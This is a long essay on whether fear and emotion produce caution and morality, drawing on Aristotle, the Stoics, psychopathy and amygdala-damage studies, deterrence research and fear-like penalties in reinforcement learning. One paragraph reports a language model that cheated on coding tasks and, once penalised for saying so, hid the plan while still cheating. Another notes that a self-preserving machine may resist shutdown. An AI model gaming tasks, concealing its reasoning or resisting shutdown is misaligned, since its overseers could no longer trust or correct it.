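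### Aristotle on fear and deliberation

Aristotle defines fear as a pain or disturbance at the thought of a destructive or painful evil that seems about to happen. He adds that fear "sets us thinking what can be done". He thinks people feel fear only while they have some faint hope of escape, because nobody deliberates when things are hopeless. Men who have been flogged nearly to death, for example, no longer feel it. He also describes the opposite case, in which people with money, strength and powerful friends become reckless because they think nothing can happen to them.

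This explains better than anything in Cicero how fear could make people careful. But someone may think about what can be done without thinking about what he ought to do. If the pharmacist found her mistake after the syringe had gone, she might think about how to reach the ward in time, or about how to alter the log. As *Aristotle's Understanding of Fear's Expression* points out, Aristotle does not clearly tie fear to any particular desire or behaviour.

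His definition also excludes distant dangers. He says that we all know we will die, but this does not trouble us because death is not close. Someone who relied on fear to make her careful would therefore overlook the danger of a drug that damages the kidneys over twenty years.

Aristotle also notices that people stay calm in danger for one of two reasons. Some passengers are calm in a storm because they have never seen bad weather, and others because they have been through it and know what to do. A calm pharmacist may likewise be very good at her job or unaware of what could go wrong, and we can't tell which from her manner.

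### Is caution fear under another name?

The Stoics replaced fear with caution, which Diogenes Laertius defines as rational avoidance. Cicero calls fear "caution destitute of reason", accompanied by dejection. Augustine and other ancient critics thought this distinction was wordplay, since the Stoics trembled and turned pale like everyone else.

The critics were right about people who tremble, but a pharmacist double-checking a dose for the five-hundredth time is different. She still believes a wrong dose is dangerous and acts to prevent it, yet her heart is steady, nothing interrupts her, and she can think about something else a minute later. She lacks several parts of an episode of fear. She also doesn't need to believe that something intolerable is coming, as a frightened person does on the Stoic account. People take precautions against tolerable harms too, such as wearing gloves to keep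 their hands from drying out when they wash dishes.

Scholars disagree about whether the sage is cautious only about vice or also about things such as illness and poverty, which the Stoics did not count as evils. The pharmacist will check the baby's dose on either view if she is determined never to act carelessly.

So caution is a different state from fear, at least when it has become a habit. But the Stoics did not show that people can acquire the habit without fear. The pharmacist began checking twice after a bad fright, and a Peripatetic could say that she is calm now only because of that fright.

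The Stoics classed sloth as a kind of fear, the dread of work to come. Fear can, for example, lead someone to leave an alarming letter unopened for a week. This also counts against the idea that fear produces diligence, although Cicero does not use the point in his reply.

### People who do not learn from punishment

If people learn caution through fear, those who feel little fear should find it hard to learn. David Lykken tested this in 1957 with inmates who had what researchers now call psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. He compared them with more anxious inmates and with people outside prison. Each participant had to learn which of four levers to press at each of 20 steps. At each step, one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Nobody asked them to avoid the shocks, but they could do so by making their mistakes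 on the other two wrong levers.

All the groups learned the sequence about equally well, but the low-anxiety inmates learned to avoid the shocks much less than the people from outside did. These inmates were evidently able to learn, but the prospect of pain had little influence on which mistakes they made.

Later experiments complicate this result. In 1970, Frank Schmauk gave inmates different penalties for the wrong choice. Those with low anxiety were again poor at avoiding shocks and verbal disapproval, but they learned to avoid losing money about as well as anyone else. In 1986, Joseph Newman and David Kosson found that psychopathic offenders made more responses that were punished than other offenders did when the task involved both rewards and penalties, but not when it involved only penalties.

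Newman suspected that the weak fear response in psychopathy was partly a problem of attention. In 2010 he and his colleagues showed 125 prisoners letters whose colour sometimes warned of a shock, and measured how strongly they startled at a sudden noise. Most people startle more when they expect a shock. In prisoners high in psychopathy, this increase was smaller than in others when the task directed their attention to something else, but normal when they had to watch for the warning.

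Lykken's experiment therefore supports the Peripatetics less than it first appears to. The inmates were careless about shocks, but some could be careful about money, and some reacted to a threat once they had to look at it. A penalty they cared about, or a reminder to look, had some of the effect that fear has in other people. These studies are also about avoiding harm to oneself, and learning to avoid every shock would not have made an inmate more considerate of others.

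### Patient S.M.

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares people with psychopathy to people with damage to the amygdala, the brain region that responded strongly in the kidney donors when they saw frightened faces. Both groups startle less under threat, learn less from unpleasant events, and sweat less while waiting for them. The best-known patient with amygdala damage is a woman known as S.M. A rare illness, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain.

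In a study published in 2011, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues tried to frighten her. She was 44 and, as *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* notes, had normal intelligence and language. She had always said that she hated snakes and spiders, but in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch larger and more dangerous ones. The researchers also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. In a haunted house she walked ahead of the group and startled an actor by poking him in the head. Scary films did not frighten her, though other films amused or disgusted her.

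Her life outside the laboratory suggests that fear helps people avoid danger. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night. She replied calmly, he let her go, and she walked through the same park the next day. Other people had also threatened her life. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, people with damage to both amygdalae rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than other people do.

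S.M. could still learn to recognise warning signs. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and followed some of them with a loud horn. She could say afterwards which colours went with the horn, but she didn't sweat in anticipation when she saw them, as other people do. Another patient, who had an intact amygdala but a damaged memory, sweated at the right colours but couldn't say which they were. S.M.'s hatred of snakes was probably similar to her knowledge of the colours, in that she knew snakes were dangerous but this didn't hold her back.

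S.M.'s case is awkward for the Stoics, who expected correct judgement to produce caution. Their best reply would be that she never fully judged the snake to be dangerous, since on their theory a person who makes that judgement acts on it. But then anyone who fails to be cautious has made the wrong judgement by definition, so nothing S.M. did could count against their theory.

In 2013, Feinstein's team terrified S.M. when they had her breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. Twin sisters with similar brain damage and twelve healthy volunteers also breathed it. All three patients panicked, compared with three of the volunteers. But while waiting to breathe the gas again, the patients did not show the physical signs of anticipation that the volunteers showed.

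S.M. can therefore feel fear, but she does not seem to feel it before harm begins, and fear that starts after that cannot make anyone careful. If the Peripatetics are right that fear makes people careful, it must be fear felt in anticipation of harm.

One woman's case is limited evidence. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites a patient with amygdala damage who expresses a normal range of emotions, and notes that half of the reported patients recognise fear normally in others. The amygdala also does more than produce fear, and a lack of fear does not plausibly explain all the effects of damage to it. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that patients with damage to one part of it were less generous than healthy people, and that their generosity fell more steeply towards people they were less close to.

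The published accounts of S.M. suggest that a person can lose most of her fear without becoming cruel. They describe her as friendly, and as a victim of crimes rather than a perpetrator. She did, however, lack care for her own safety.

### Fearful children and conscience

Fear may still help children acquire a conscience. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied this since the early 1990s by leaving children alone with a temptation, which comes close to testing what a person does when nobody is watching. In one test, a child plays a throwing game that is nearly impossible to win without cheating, and the adult leaves the room while a camera runs.

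In 1997, Kochanska reported on children she had first seen as toddlers and tested again at four and five. Fearful children developed a stronger conscience if their mothers used gentle discipline and avoided threats and force. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless children, who did better if they had a secure and responsive relationship with their mothers. Kochanska suggests that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child just uncomfortable enough to take in the message, while a fearless child hardly notices it. Harsher discipline would not help, since it makes a fearless child angry, so the child needs a different reason to cooperate, such as affection for the mother.

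The finding about fearful children fits the view of the Peripatetics, who wanted moderate emotion. But fearless children reached the same result in another way, which fits the view of the Peripatetics' opponents. Kochanska did not choose how the mothers behaved, so some of the differences may have come from the children themselves or from genes they shared with their mothers.

A later study is more relevant to the claim about diligence. Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray (2001) followed just over a hundred children from 14 to 45 months. They asked the children to leave some attractive toys alone and to tidy up others, and recorded whether they complied willingly or only under pressure. Fearful children were more willing to leave the toys alone, but no more willing to tidy up. Fear seems good at stopping people from doing things, whereas diligence mostly means carrying on with something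 dull.

Children can also draw on what psychologists call effortful control, the ability to hold back from what one most wants to do and do something else. In two studies of 57 and 99 children, Kochanska and her colleagues (2009) found that effortful control predicted less disruptive behaviour among children who felt little guilt, but not among those who felt a lot. Either guilt or effortful control was apparently enough to limit disruptive behaviour, as we would expect if effortful control can serve the same function as guilt.

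### Does the threat of punishment work?

Governments have tested the Peripatetic claim on a larger scale, since criminal law relies on people's fear of it. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people commit fewer crimes when they think the police are likely to catch them, but that lengthening already long sentences deters very little crime.

A one-in-ten chance of a £500 fine and a one-in-two chance of a £100 fine both cost £50 on average, so a calculating agent that cared only about the average would treat them alike. A risk-averse one would be deterred more by the £500 fine. Real offenders, however, seem to be deterred more by the likelihood of punishment than by its severity. Aristotle would predict this, since he said that evils frighten us only when they seem near and likely. But it could also be because offenders don't know what the sentences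 are, or care little about what happens to them in ten years.

The severity of punishment has some effect. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared them with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The threat of the longer sentence reduced arrests by roughly a fifth, but the law also kept many people in prison for decades.

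The evidence for quick and certain punishment is also mixed. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) evaluated a programme in Hawaii that promptly jailed people on probation for a few days after every breach, such as a failed drug test. They assigned 493 people at random to the programme or to ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of those in the programme for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the others. A later trial with about 1,500 people at four sites on the American mainland found no clear overall difference in new arrests.

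Threats tend to work only where someone is checking. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) audited Danish taxpayers at random. Hardly anyone had cheated on wages and other income that someone else reported to the tax office, but evasion was common on income that only the taxpayer knew about.

A threat can also displace a better motive. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, the parents had felt they ought not to keep the teachers waiting, and then came to see lateness as something they could buy.

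None of these studies measured fear, so they don't show that fear caused the deterrence. A company feels nothing but still obeys a law if breaking it would be expensive. Deterrence requires an agent that cares about the penalty and expects to incur it for breaking the rule, and a machine could do both.

### When fear makes people worse

Fear can spoil the work it is supposed to improve. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the brighter of two boxes by giving them shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with strong shocks when the difference was obvious, but with moderate ones when it was hard to see. The groups were tiny, and psychologists have read far too much into the results, but they fit the Peripatetic view that emotion is useful in moderation. Checking a decimal point is more like the hard task than the easy one, so strong fear may help less than moderate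 fear.

Fear also gives people a reason to lie. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2011) tested 84 children aged three and four at two schools in West Africa, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An experimenter told each child not to look at a toy and then left the room. Most children at both schools looked. When the experimenter asked whether they had, children from the punitive school were more likely to lie and better at keeping up the lie. Fear of punishment had not made them obey when they were alone, but it had apparently made them better at hiding their disobedience. The researchers could not assign children to schools, so differences between the families may also have affected the results.

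Hospitals have the same difficulty with adults. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected nursing teams with better leadership to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but found that they reported more mistakes. Nurses seem to have kept quiet on wards where they expected blame. If the pharmacist is afraid of losing her job over a mistake, her fear may help her avoid another one, but it may also lead her to hide the first from everyone else.

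Something similar can happen in a machine that feels nothing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a language model sometimes wrote in its working notes that it was going to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for writing this during training, it eventually stopped mentioning the plan but often kept cheating.

### Engineered fear

Engineers have tried to build fear into machines on purpose, which is different from finding a representation of nervousness in a language model that nobody designed to have one. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to stop agents from forgetting the dangers they had learned to avoid. The Q-learning agents they studied learn by trial and error from a store of recent experiences. Once an agent has learned to avoid accidents, its old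 accidents drop out of the store, so it forgets what was wrong with them and gradually starts causing them again. The researchers illustrate the problem with an imagined self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it shouldn't.

A simple game illustrates the problem. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands but falls off if she goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learns to stay back from the edge. With further training, it starts walking uphill wherever it is and falls again.

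Lipton and his colleagues added a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe, it stores the last few positions before the disaster in a permanent record of danger. It also keeps a record of safe positions and learns to tell the two apart. For any new position *s′* it gives a danger score, *F*(*s′*), between 0 and 1. The agent's learning target is then:

*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *λF*(*s′*)

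Here *r* is the immediate reward, max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the agent's estimate of the best it can do from the next position, and *λ* sets the weight of the danger score. An ordinary agent uses the same target without the last term.

Suppose a hospital robot can take a shortcut worth 10 or a safe route worth 6. The shortcut has a danger score of 0.3, and the weight on danger is 40, as in the hill game. The shortcut then scores 10 − 40 × 0.3 = −2, so the robot learns to take the safe route. Any weight above 13.3 would have the same effect. But if the fear model wrongly gives the shortcut a danger score of 0.05, the total is 8 and the robot takes it. Even with the correct danger score, the robot would take the shortcut if a more urgent delivery raised its value to 30, because 30 − 12 = 18. The weight determines how much reward the robot needs to accept a given level of danger, so a high enough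 reward will still lead it to take the dangerous route.

In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also did well at balancing a pole on a cart and improved scores in three Atari games. In one of these, Seaquest, the agent scored more points but lost lives about as often as before. The researchers suspect that it learned to trade lives for points.

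In the same experiments, reminding an ordinary agent of its past catastrophes more often did not help. The agent apparently needed to learn about the approach to danger as well as the disaster itself. On the pole-balancing task, some agents had a fear model that gave no warning until five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to recover. The successful agents often had danger scores between 0.1 and 0.5 well beforehand. Mild worry early on was more useful than certainty just before the fall, and S.M. lacks this early worry.

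Lipton and colleagues also proved that an agent using their method loses little reward if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends a share *ε* of its time in the danger zone, the agent's average reward is at most *λε* below the best possible. With a weight *λ* of 40 and a share *ε* of 1 per cent, this allows a loss of up to 0.4 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is therefore much less reassuring for tasks that require working close to danger, such as assisting a surgeon, than for tasks that never do.

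Despite its name, intrinsic fear resembles Stoic caution more than an emotion. The penalty changes what the agent learns, so the trained agent prefers the safe route and nothing interrupts it at the moment of danger. However, the agent does not understand why the edge is dangerous, and a Stoic would insist on that understanding.

One drawback is that the agent must experience some catastrophes before it can learn to fear them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) address this by copying how children learn fears from their parents. They show the agent a few short sequences of images that lead up to a disaster. The agent stores these in memory, compares them with what it sees, and receives a penalty that grows with the resemblance. They tested the agent in a simulated street where it must stay on the pavement and stepping into the road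 ends the attempt without explanation. It learned to avoid the road.

This is useful for an expensive robot that could be damaged if it had to learn about stairs by falling down them. But someone has to know the dangers in advance and supply the examples. Sanchez and colleagues include a term in their equations for how reliable a teacher is, but they set it to 1, so the agent trusts its teacher completely and could acquire a baseless fear as easily as a child does. The agent may also become too fearful. When they changed the threshold at which its fear response switches on, it showed a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. They have so far tested the method only in this one simulated setting.

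Other engineers set a limit on danger instead of a fixed penalty. The designer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the training method raises the penalty for as long as the agent exceeds that limit. Borong Zhang and colleagues used this approach to train household robots in simulation in *SafeVLA* (2025). They reported over 80 per cent less unsafe behaviour than with an earlier method, and no loss of success at the tasks. Under this approach, a large reward can't justify exceeding the limit. However, the limit usually applies to the average danger across trips. If the hospital robot's limit is 0.05, it can take the shortcut on one trip in six, because 0.3 ÷ 6 is 0.05. It would earn slightly more this way than by always taking the safe route, but the people it met on those trips would still face the shortcut's full danger of 0.3.

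In all three methods, the agent avoids only what its designers have marked as a catastrophe. Lipton's game-players treated the loss of their own lives as the catastrophe, and Sanchez's agent learned to avoid its own death. These agents resemble Aristotle's frightened man, who dreads pain and loss but not wickedness. A machine that avoids its own destruction may also come to resist being switched off. Lipton and his colleagues mention a different kind of catastrophe, in which a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave cuts the customer. A designer could similarly give a machine that dispenses drugs a danger score for overdoses. The score would have to depend on the dose that reached the baby rather than the dose in the log, or the machine would have the same incentive as a frightened pharmacist to alter the log.

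## Whether moral reasoning works without emotion: brain injury and psychopathy

S.M. lost most of her fear and stayed friendly, perhaps because she kept her other emotions. Some people lose several emotions at once, and others seem never to have had them. They can be intelligent and know what everyone around them considers right, yet they ruin their own lives or harm other people. Many philosophers and psychologists conclude that good conduct requires emotion as well as intelligence and knowledge of the rules. If they are right, the Stoics were wrong about much more than fear or pity, and a machine that can state moral rules but feels nothing may also fail to behave well.

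### Hume and Kant on what moves people

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason, which he called "the slave of the passions", cannot by itself move anyone to act. A woman may work out that a glass contains water, but she will leave it on the table unless she wants a drink. On his view, a man who works out that he is hurting someone will stop only if he cares about the harm or wants something else that stopping would bring him.

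Hume's passions include more than emotions. He thought that some, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A nurse who looks in on her patients because she wants them to recover is acting on a passion in his sense, even if her pulse never changes. So Hume could accept that people sometimes act well without feeling emotion at the time, and refuting him would require someone who acted well without wanting anything.

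Kant thought that reason alone can move people to act. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who enjoyed helping others until his own sorrows ended his sympathy. The man makes himself help someone anyway, simply because it is his duty, and Kant thinks his conduct then has moral worth for the first time. Kant allowed for one moral feeling, respect for the moral law, but he thought that reason produces it.

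Kant would therefore expect a person who lost pity and guilt but kept his reason to be able to do the right thing. Hume would expect him to fail unless he still cared about other people in some way. Certain brain injuries seem to provide a test of these predictions.

### A man who knew what to do

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) retells the history of the best-known patient, a man called E.V.R. He had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery for a tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. He then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his long marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better,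 on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had forgotten how people ought to behave, and found that he had not. He could think of many solutions to an awkward social problem and foresee their consequences, and he reasoned normally about moral dilemmas. But after one of the test sessions he said that he still wouldn't know what to do.

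In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes another patient with similar damage, who drove to the laboratory on an icy day. A driver ahead of him panicked, braked and skidded off the road, but the patient crossed the same patch of ice calmly and safely. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each date. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second of the two dates, he agreed at once.

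A Stoic would admire the patient's driving. The appointment is harder for a Stoic to explain, because the patient reasoned well but could not stop reasoning. De Sousa would expect this if emotions make a few considerations stand out and spare people from working through the rest.

### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. "Somatic" means bodily, and the hypothesis works roughly like this:

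1. Something good or bad happens to a person and produces an emotion, with changes in the body.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that kind of situation with that bodily state.
3. When the person later considers an option that might lead to a similar outcome, this part of the brain brings the bodily state back. It may also take a shortcut and reproduce the brain's pattern for that state while the body stays as it was.
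4. The returning state marks the option as good or bad, whether or not the person notices it.
5. The person drops some options quickly and reasons about those that remain.

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) compares a negative marker to an "alarm bell". On this account, E.V.R. can still describe a bad outcome, but thinking about it doesn't set off the alarm.

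Damasio's group designed the Iowa gambling task to imitate real decisions under uncertainty. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins play money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Several, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
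| C | $50 | Several, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Nobody tells the players any of this. In an experiment the group published in 1997, healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from decks A and B, and to avoid them, while they still could not say which decks were bad. They had a hunch by about the fiftieth card and understood the game by about the eightieth. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated after wins and losses but not before drawing. They kept drawing from the bad decks, and several did so even after working out which decks were bad.

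The players may have known more than they said, which would cast doubt on the idea that made the experiment famous, that the body reacts to a bad deck before the player knows it is bad. The researchers had asked them only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 20 students and asked much more specific questions. After the first 20 cards, and every ten after that, the students rated each deck and estimated what it won and lost. At every stage, most of them identified one of the two decks that had paid them best so far as the best. They reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it. So the original players' sweating may have been a reaction to what they already knew.

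The sweating may not even be a warning. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues (2002) that altered the game so the good decks had larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, though they rightly preferred them.

A simpler explanation for the patients' losses is that they form a habit easily but have trouble dropping it. The first nine cards in deck B all win, so these patients would get used to choosing it while they were $900 ahead, and keep returning to it after the $1,250 loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players.

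Bechara and his colleagues replied that their hypothesis never depended on players being ignorant. They hold that an emotional signal has to come between what people know and what they do, and they argue that dropping a habit may itself need such a signal. They would therefore expect a patient to draw from a deck despite knowing it is bad. They also ask why such a patient does not sweat, if sweating comes from knowledge. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury may cut the links from knowledge to both choice and sweating. In that case, the missing sweat response is another effect of the injury, not the cause of the bad choices.

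Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis, partly because it has several versions. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates a general version, in which people need bodily states to make any decision, from a more specific one, in which these states help people anticipate long-term outcomes. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders consider none of the criticisms fatal. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that emotions guide decisions by way of the body, and treats the hypothesis as a weakened revival of William James's theory of emotion. North and O'Carroll found in 2001 that people whose spinal injuries cut off much of the feedback from their bodies performed normally on the gambling task. Damasio can answer that their brains simulated the missing bodily states, but this makes it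 hard to say what result would count against his hypothesis.

The bodily part of the theory is therefore weak. The looser idea, that these patients have trouble turning knowledge into choice, has much better support, though emotion may be only part of the trouble. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who prefer A to B and B to C, but then choose C over A. Other patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten all they wanted of it. Both groups seem to have trouble keeping track of how much things are worth. A machine that gives each option a number and picks the highest will not make the first of these mistakes.

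Less emotion can also improve decisions. In 2005, Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. People with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 per cent of rounds, while healthy people bet in about 58 per cent because they became cautious after losing.

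In both games, the players can harm only themselves. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like E.V.R. are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. E.V.R.'s case is mainly about a loss of prudence, not a turn to wickedness.

### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested moral judgement more directly. The study compared six patients who had ventromedial damage with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The ventromedial patients all showed much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal in daily life. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action proposed in each.

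In some scenarios the harm was indirect, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and all three groups gave similar answers. In 21 others the harm was direct and personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirteen of these divided the people in the comparison groups, and in each a larger share of the patients said they would do the harm. The odds that a patient would say yes were about five times those for the other groups. In the remaining eight, such as one where a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients refused every time, as almost everyone else did.

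Koenigs and his colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in certain dilemmas. They suggest that the patients rely on rules they still know, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. The patients answer like everyone else unless these rules conflict. In those cases, most people feel an aversion that decides their answer, but the patients don't feel it.

The eight easy cases matter at least as much as the hard ones. Patients with severely reduced guilt and empathy still said that they would not abandon a baby for their own convenience. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral judgement breaks down without emotion, although the patients had decades of normal emotions before their injuries.

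We also can't assume that the patients got the hard cases wrong. Many philosophers think that one should kill one person to save five. The question "Would you...?" is also about what a person would do, not what is right. A healthy man might think that he ought to push but know that he could not bring himself to do it. And with only six patients, one unusual person could change the result a good deal.

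"Utilitarian" is a misleading word for these patients. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, but Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with this damage share less money with anonymous partners than other people do. The patients also reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. These refusals leave both players poorer, and Koenigs and his colleagues attribute them to poorly controlled anger. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, argue that the two results together rule out a general blunting of emotion, and that the patients have lost some moral feelings but kept or even strengthened others.

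This undermines the general argument, which depends on finding people who reason well and feel little. These patients have lost much of their guilt and sympathy but are often irritable and quick to anger. The Stoics wanted people to get rid of anger along with the other emotions, so patients who have lost pity but still anger easily don't test their proposal.

We have better reason to think that the patients judge badly when someone tries to do harm and fails. Suppose a woman puts sugar in a colleague's coffee, believing it is poison. Most people condemn her, but patients with ventromedial damage are more lenient because nobody was harmed. On almost any moral theory, she did something seriously wrong. But the patients' error may come from how they use information about other people's minds. They also have trouble working out what one person thinks about another's feelings, so they may have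 lost some understanding as well as some emotion.

Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were more emotionally aroused than healthy people during the dilemmas and more often refused to harm one person to save others. This strengthens the case that emotion influences such answers, but it doesn't establish how much emotion a good judge should have.

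### When the damage comes early

E.V.R. had 35 years to acquire habits and principles before his operation. People who suffer similar damage as small children are often much worse off. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., who was born with damage to both frontal lobes. From an early age he behaved badly towards others and disregarded his own safety. Although his intelligence was average, as he grew up he lied incessantly, stole cars and got into fights, and his school expelled him.

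In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave the same kind of dilemmas to people whose brains were damaged early in life. Unlike patients injured as adults, these people approved of some violent acts that would benefit only themselves.

So emotion may matter more for acquiring a conscience than for using one. Kochanska's studies of fearful and fearless children support this, though she found that an affectionate relationship could take the place of fear. The evidence from early injuries is weaker than it looks, because very few people have them and an early injury may disrupt many kinds of learning. If the idea is right, it matters a great deal where an artificial agent gets its values. It may not need emotions to apply what people have already learned with the help of theirs, but an agent that had to discover from scratch that cruelty is bad would be more like J.P.

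Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, describe a man, J.S., who became callous as well as imprudent after an injury to the right side of the front of his brain. He was aggressive and disregarded others. Unlike many patients with ventromedial damage, he had no trouble dropping a habit once it was no longer rewarded. But he was bad at recognising anger and disgust in faces, and at working out when a character in a story would be angry, afraid or embarrassed. Blair and Cipolotti suggest that people normally hold back partly because they expect others to be angry, and that J.S. had stopped expecting it. On this account, the emotion that restrains us is partly other people's, and predicting their anger might help restrain a machine too.

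### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

The patients with brain injuries are mostly a danger to themselves. Psychopathy looks like better evidence about morality, because people with this disorder do harm others.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether people with psychopathy understand what makes an act wrong. Before they start school, most children judge that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Blair tested for this distinction by telling stories about such misdeeds to ten people with psychopathy and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He asked how bad each act was, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if no rule forbade it.

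The people with psychopathy drew much less of a distinction than the others between hitting and talking in class. They said that both were wrong whatever the rules were, whereas Blair had predicted that they would treat both as wrong only because of the rules. He suspected that they were trying to look reformed because they hoped to be released. They were also less likely than the others to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

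Philosophers have drawn strong conclusions from this finding. Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths reason as well as other people but still fail to grasp morality, so the ability to tell right from wrong must come from emotion rather than reason. But ten people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and they may have been trying to impress their doctors.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a moral test that they could not do well on by calling every act wrong. The prisoners were told that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and were asked to say which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. Higher scores on some parts of the psychopathy measure, including shallow emotion, went with slightly worse performance, but so did lower intelligence. The researchers concluded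 that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld also found only weak links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement and reasoning, with correlations between about 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, a person's psychopathy score is of very little use in predicting how they will answer a moral question.

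In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argue that philosophers often treat disputed findings about psychopathy as settled, overlook studies that found no effect, and turn small average differences between groups into claims about what "the psychopath" is like. People with the diagnosis vary a great deal, and some do well on tests that psychopaths supposedly fail.

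The diagnosis of psychopathy causes a further difficulty. Clinicians usually make it with a checklist that gives points for lack of remorse and shallow emotion, but also for juvenile delinquency and for committing many kinds of crime. The finding that psychopaths feel little remorse and behave badly therefore partly repeats the criteria used to diagnose them. Researchers also find most of their subjects in prison, so they are unlikely to study people with equally shallow emotions who keep their promises and pay their taxes.

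The evidence fits the simpler view that many psychopaths know an act is wrong but do not much care. This is closer to Hume than to Kant, since their knowledge does not motivate them. Yet psychopaths are often bad at looking after themselves too. They give up long-term plans for a moment's excitement and, as the experiments with electric shocks suggested, may pay too little attention to threats. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett takes this as a sign of defective reasoning. In her view, a person who can't let next year's interests influence what he does today is not a clear example of someone who reasons well and lacks only feeling.

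### Kennett on autism and conscience

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett bases her main argument on a comparison between psychopaths and autistic people. She took both groups to have reduced empathy. But many autistic people are conscientious, and some are unusually strict about honesty and fairness. They may have to work out by explicit reasoning what other people understand immediately, and they do so because they want to act rightly. Kennett concludes that wanting to act for good reasons is what makes someone a moral agent, as Kant thought, and that empathy is not essential.

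If Kennett is right, empathy is one of several routes to moral concern. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, even when they have great difficulty working out what other people believe.

However, a later study by Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) found that boys with psychopathic tendencies knew what others were thinking but cared less about victims. Autistic boys in the study found it harder to take another person's point of view, but cared about victims as much as other boys did. If that is typical, autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but do not lack fellow feeling, so they are not an example of conscience without it.

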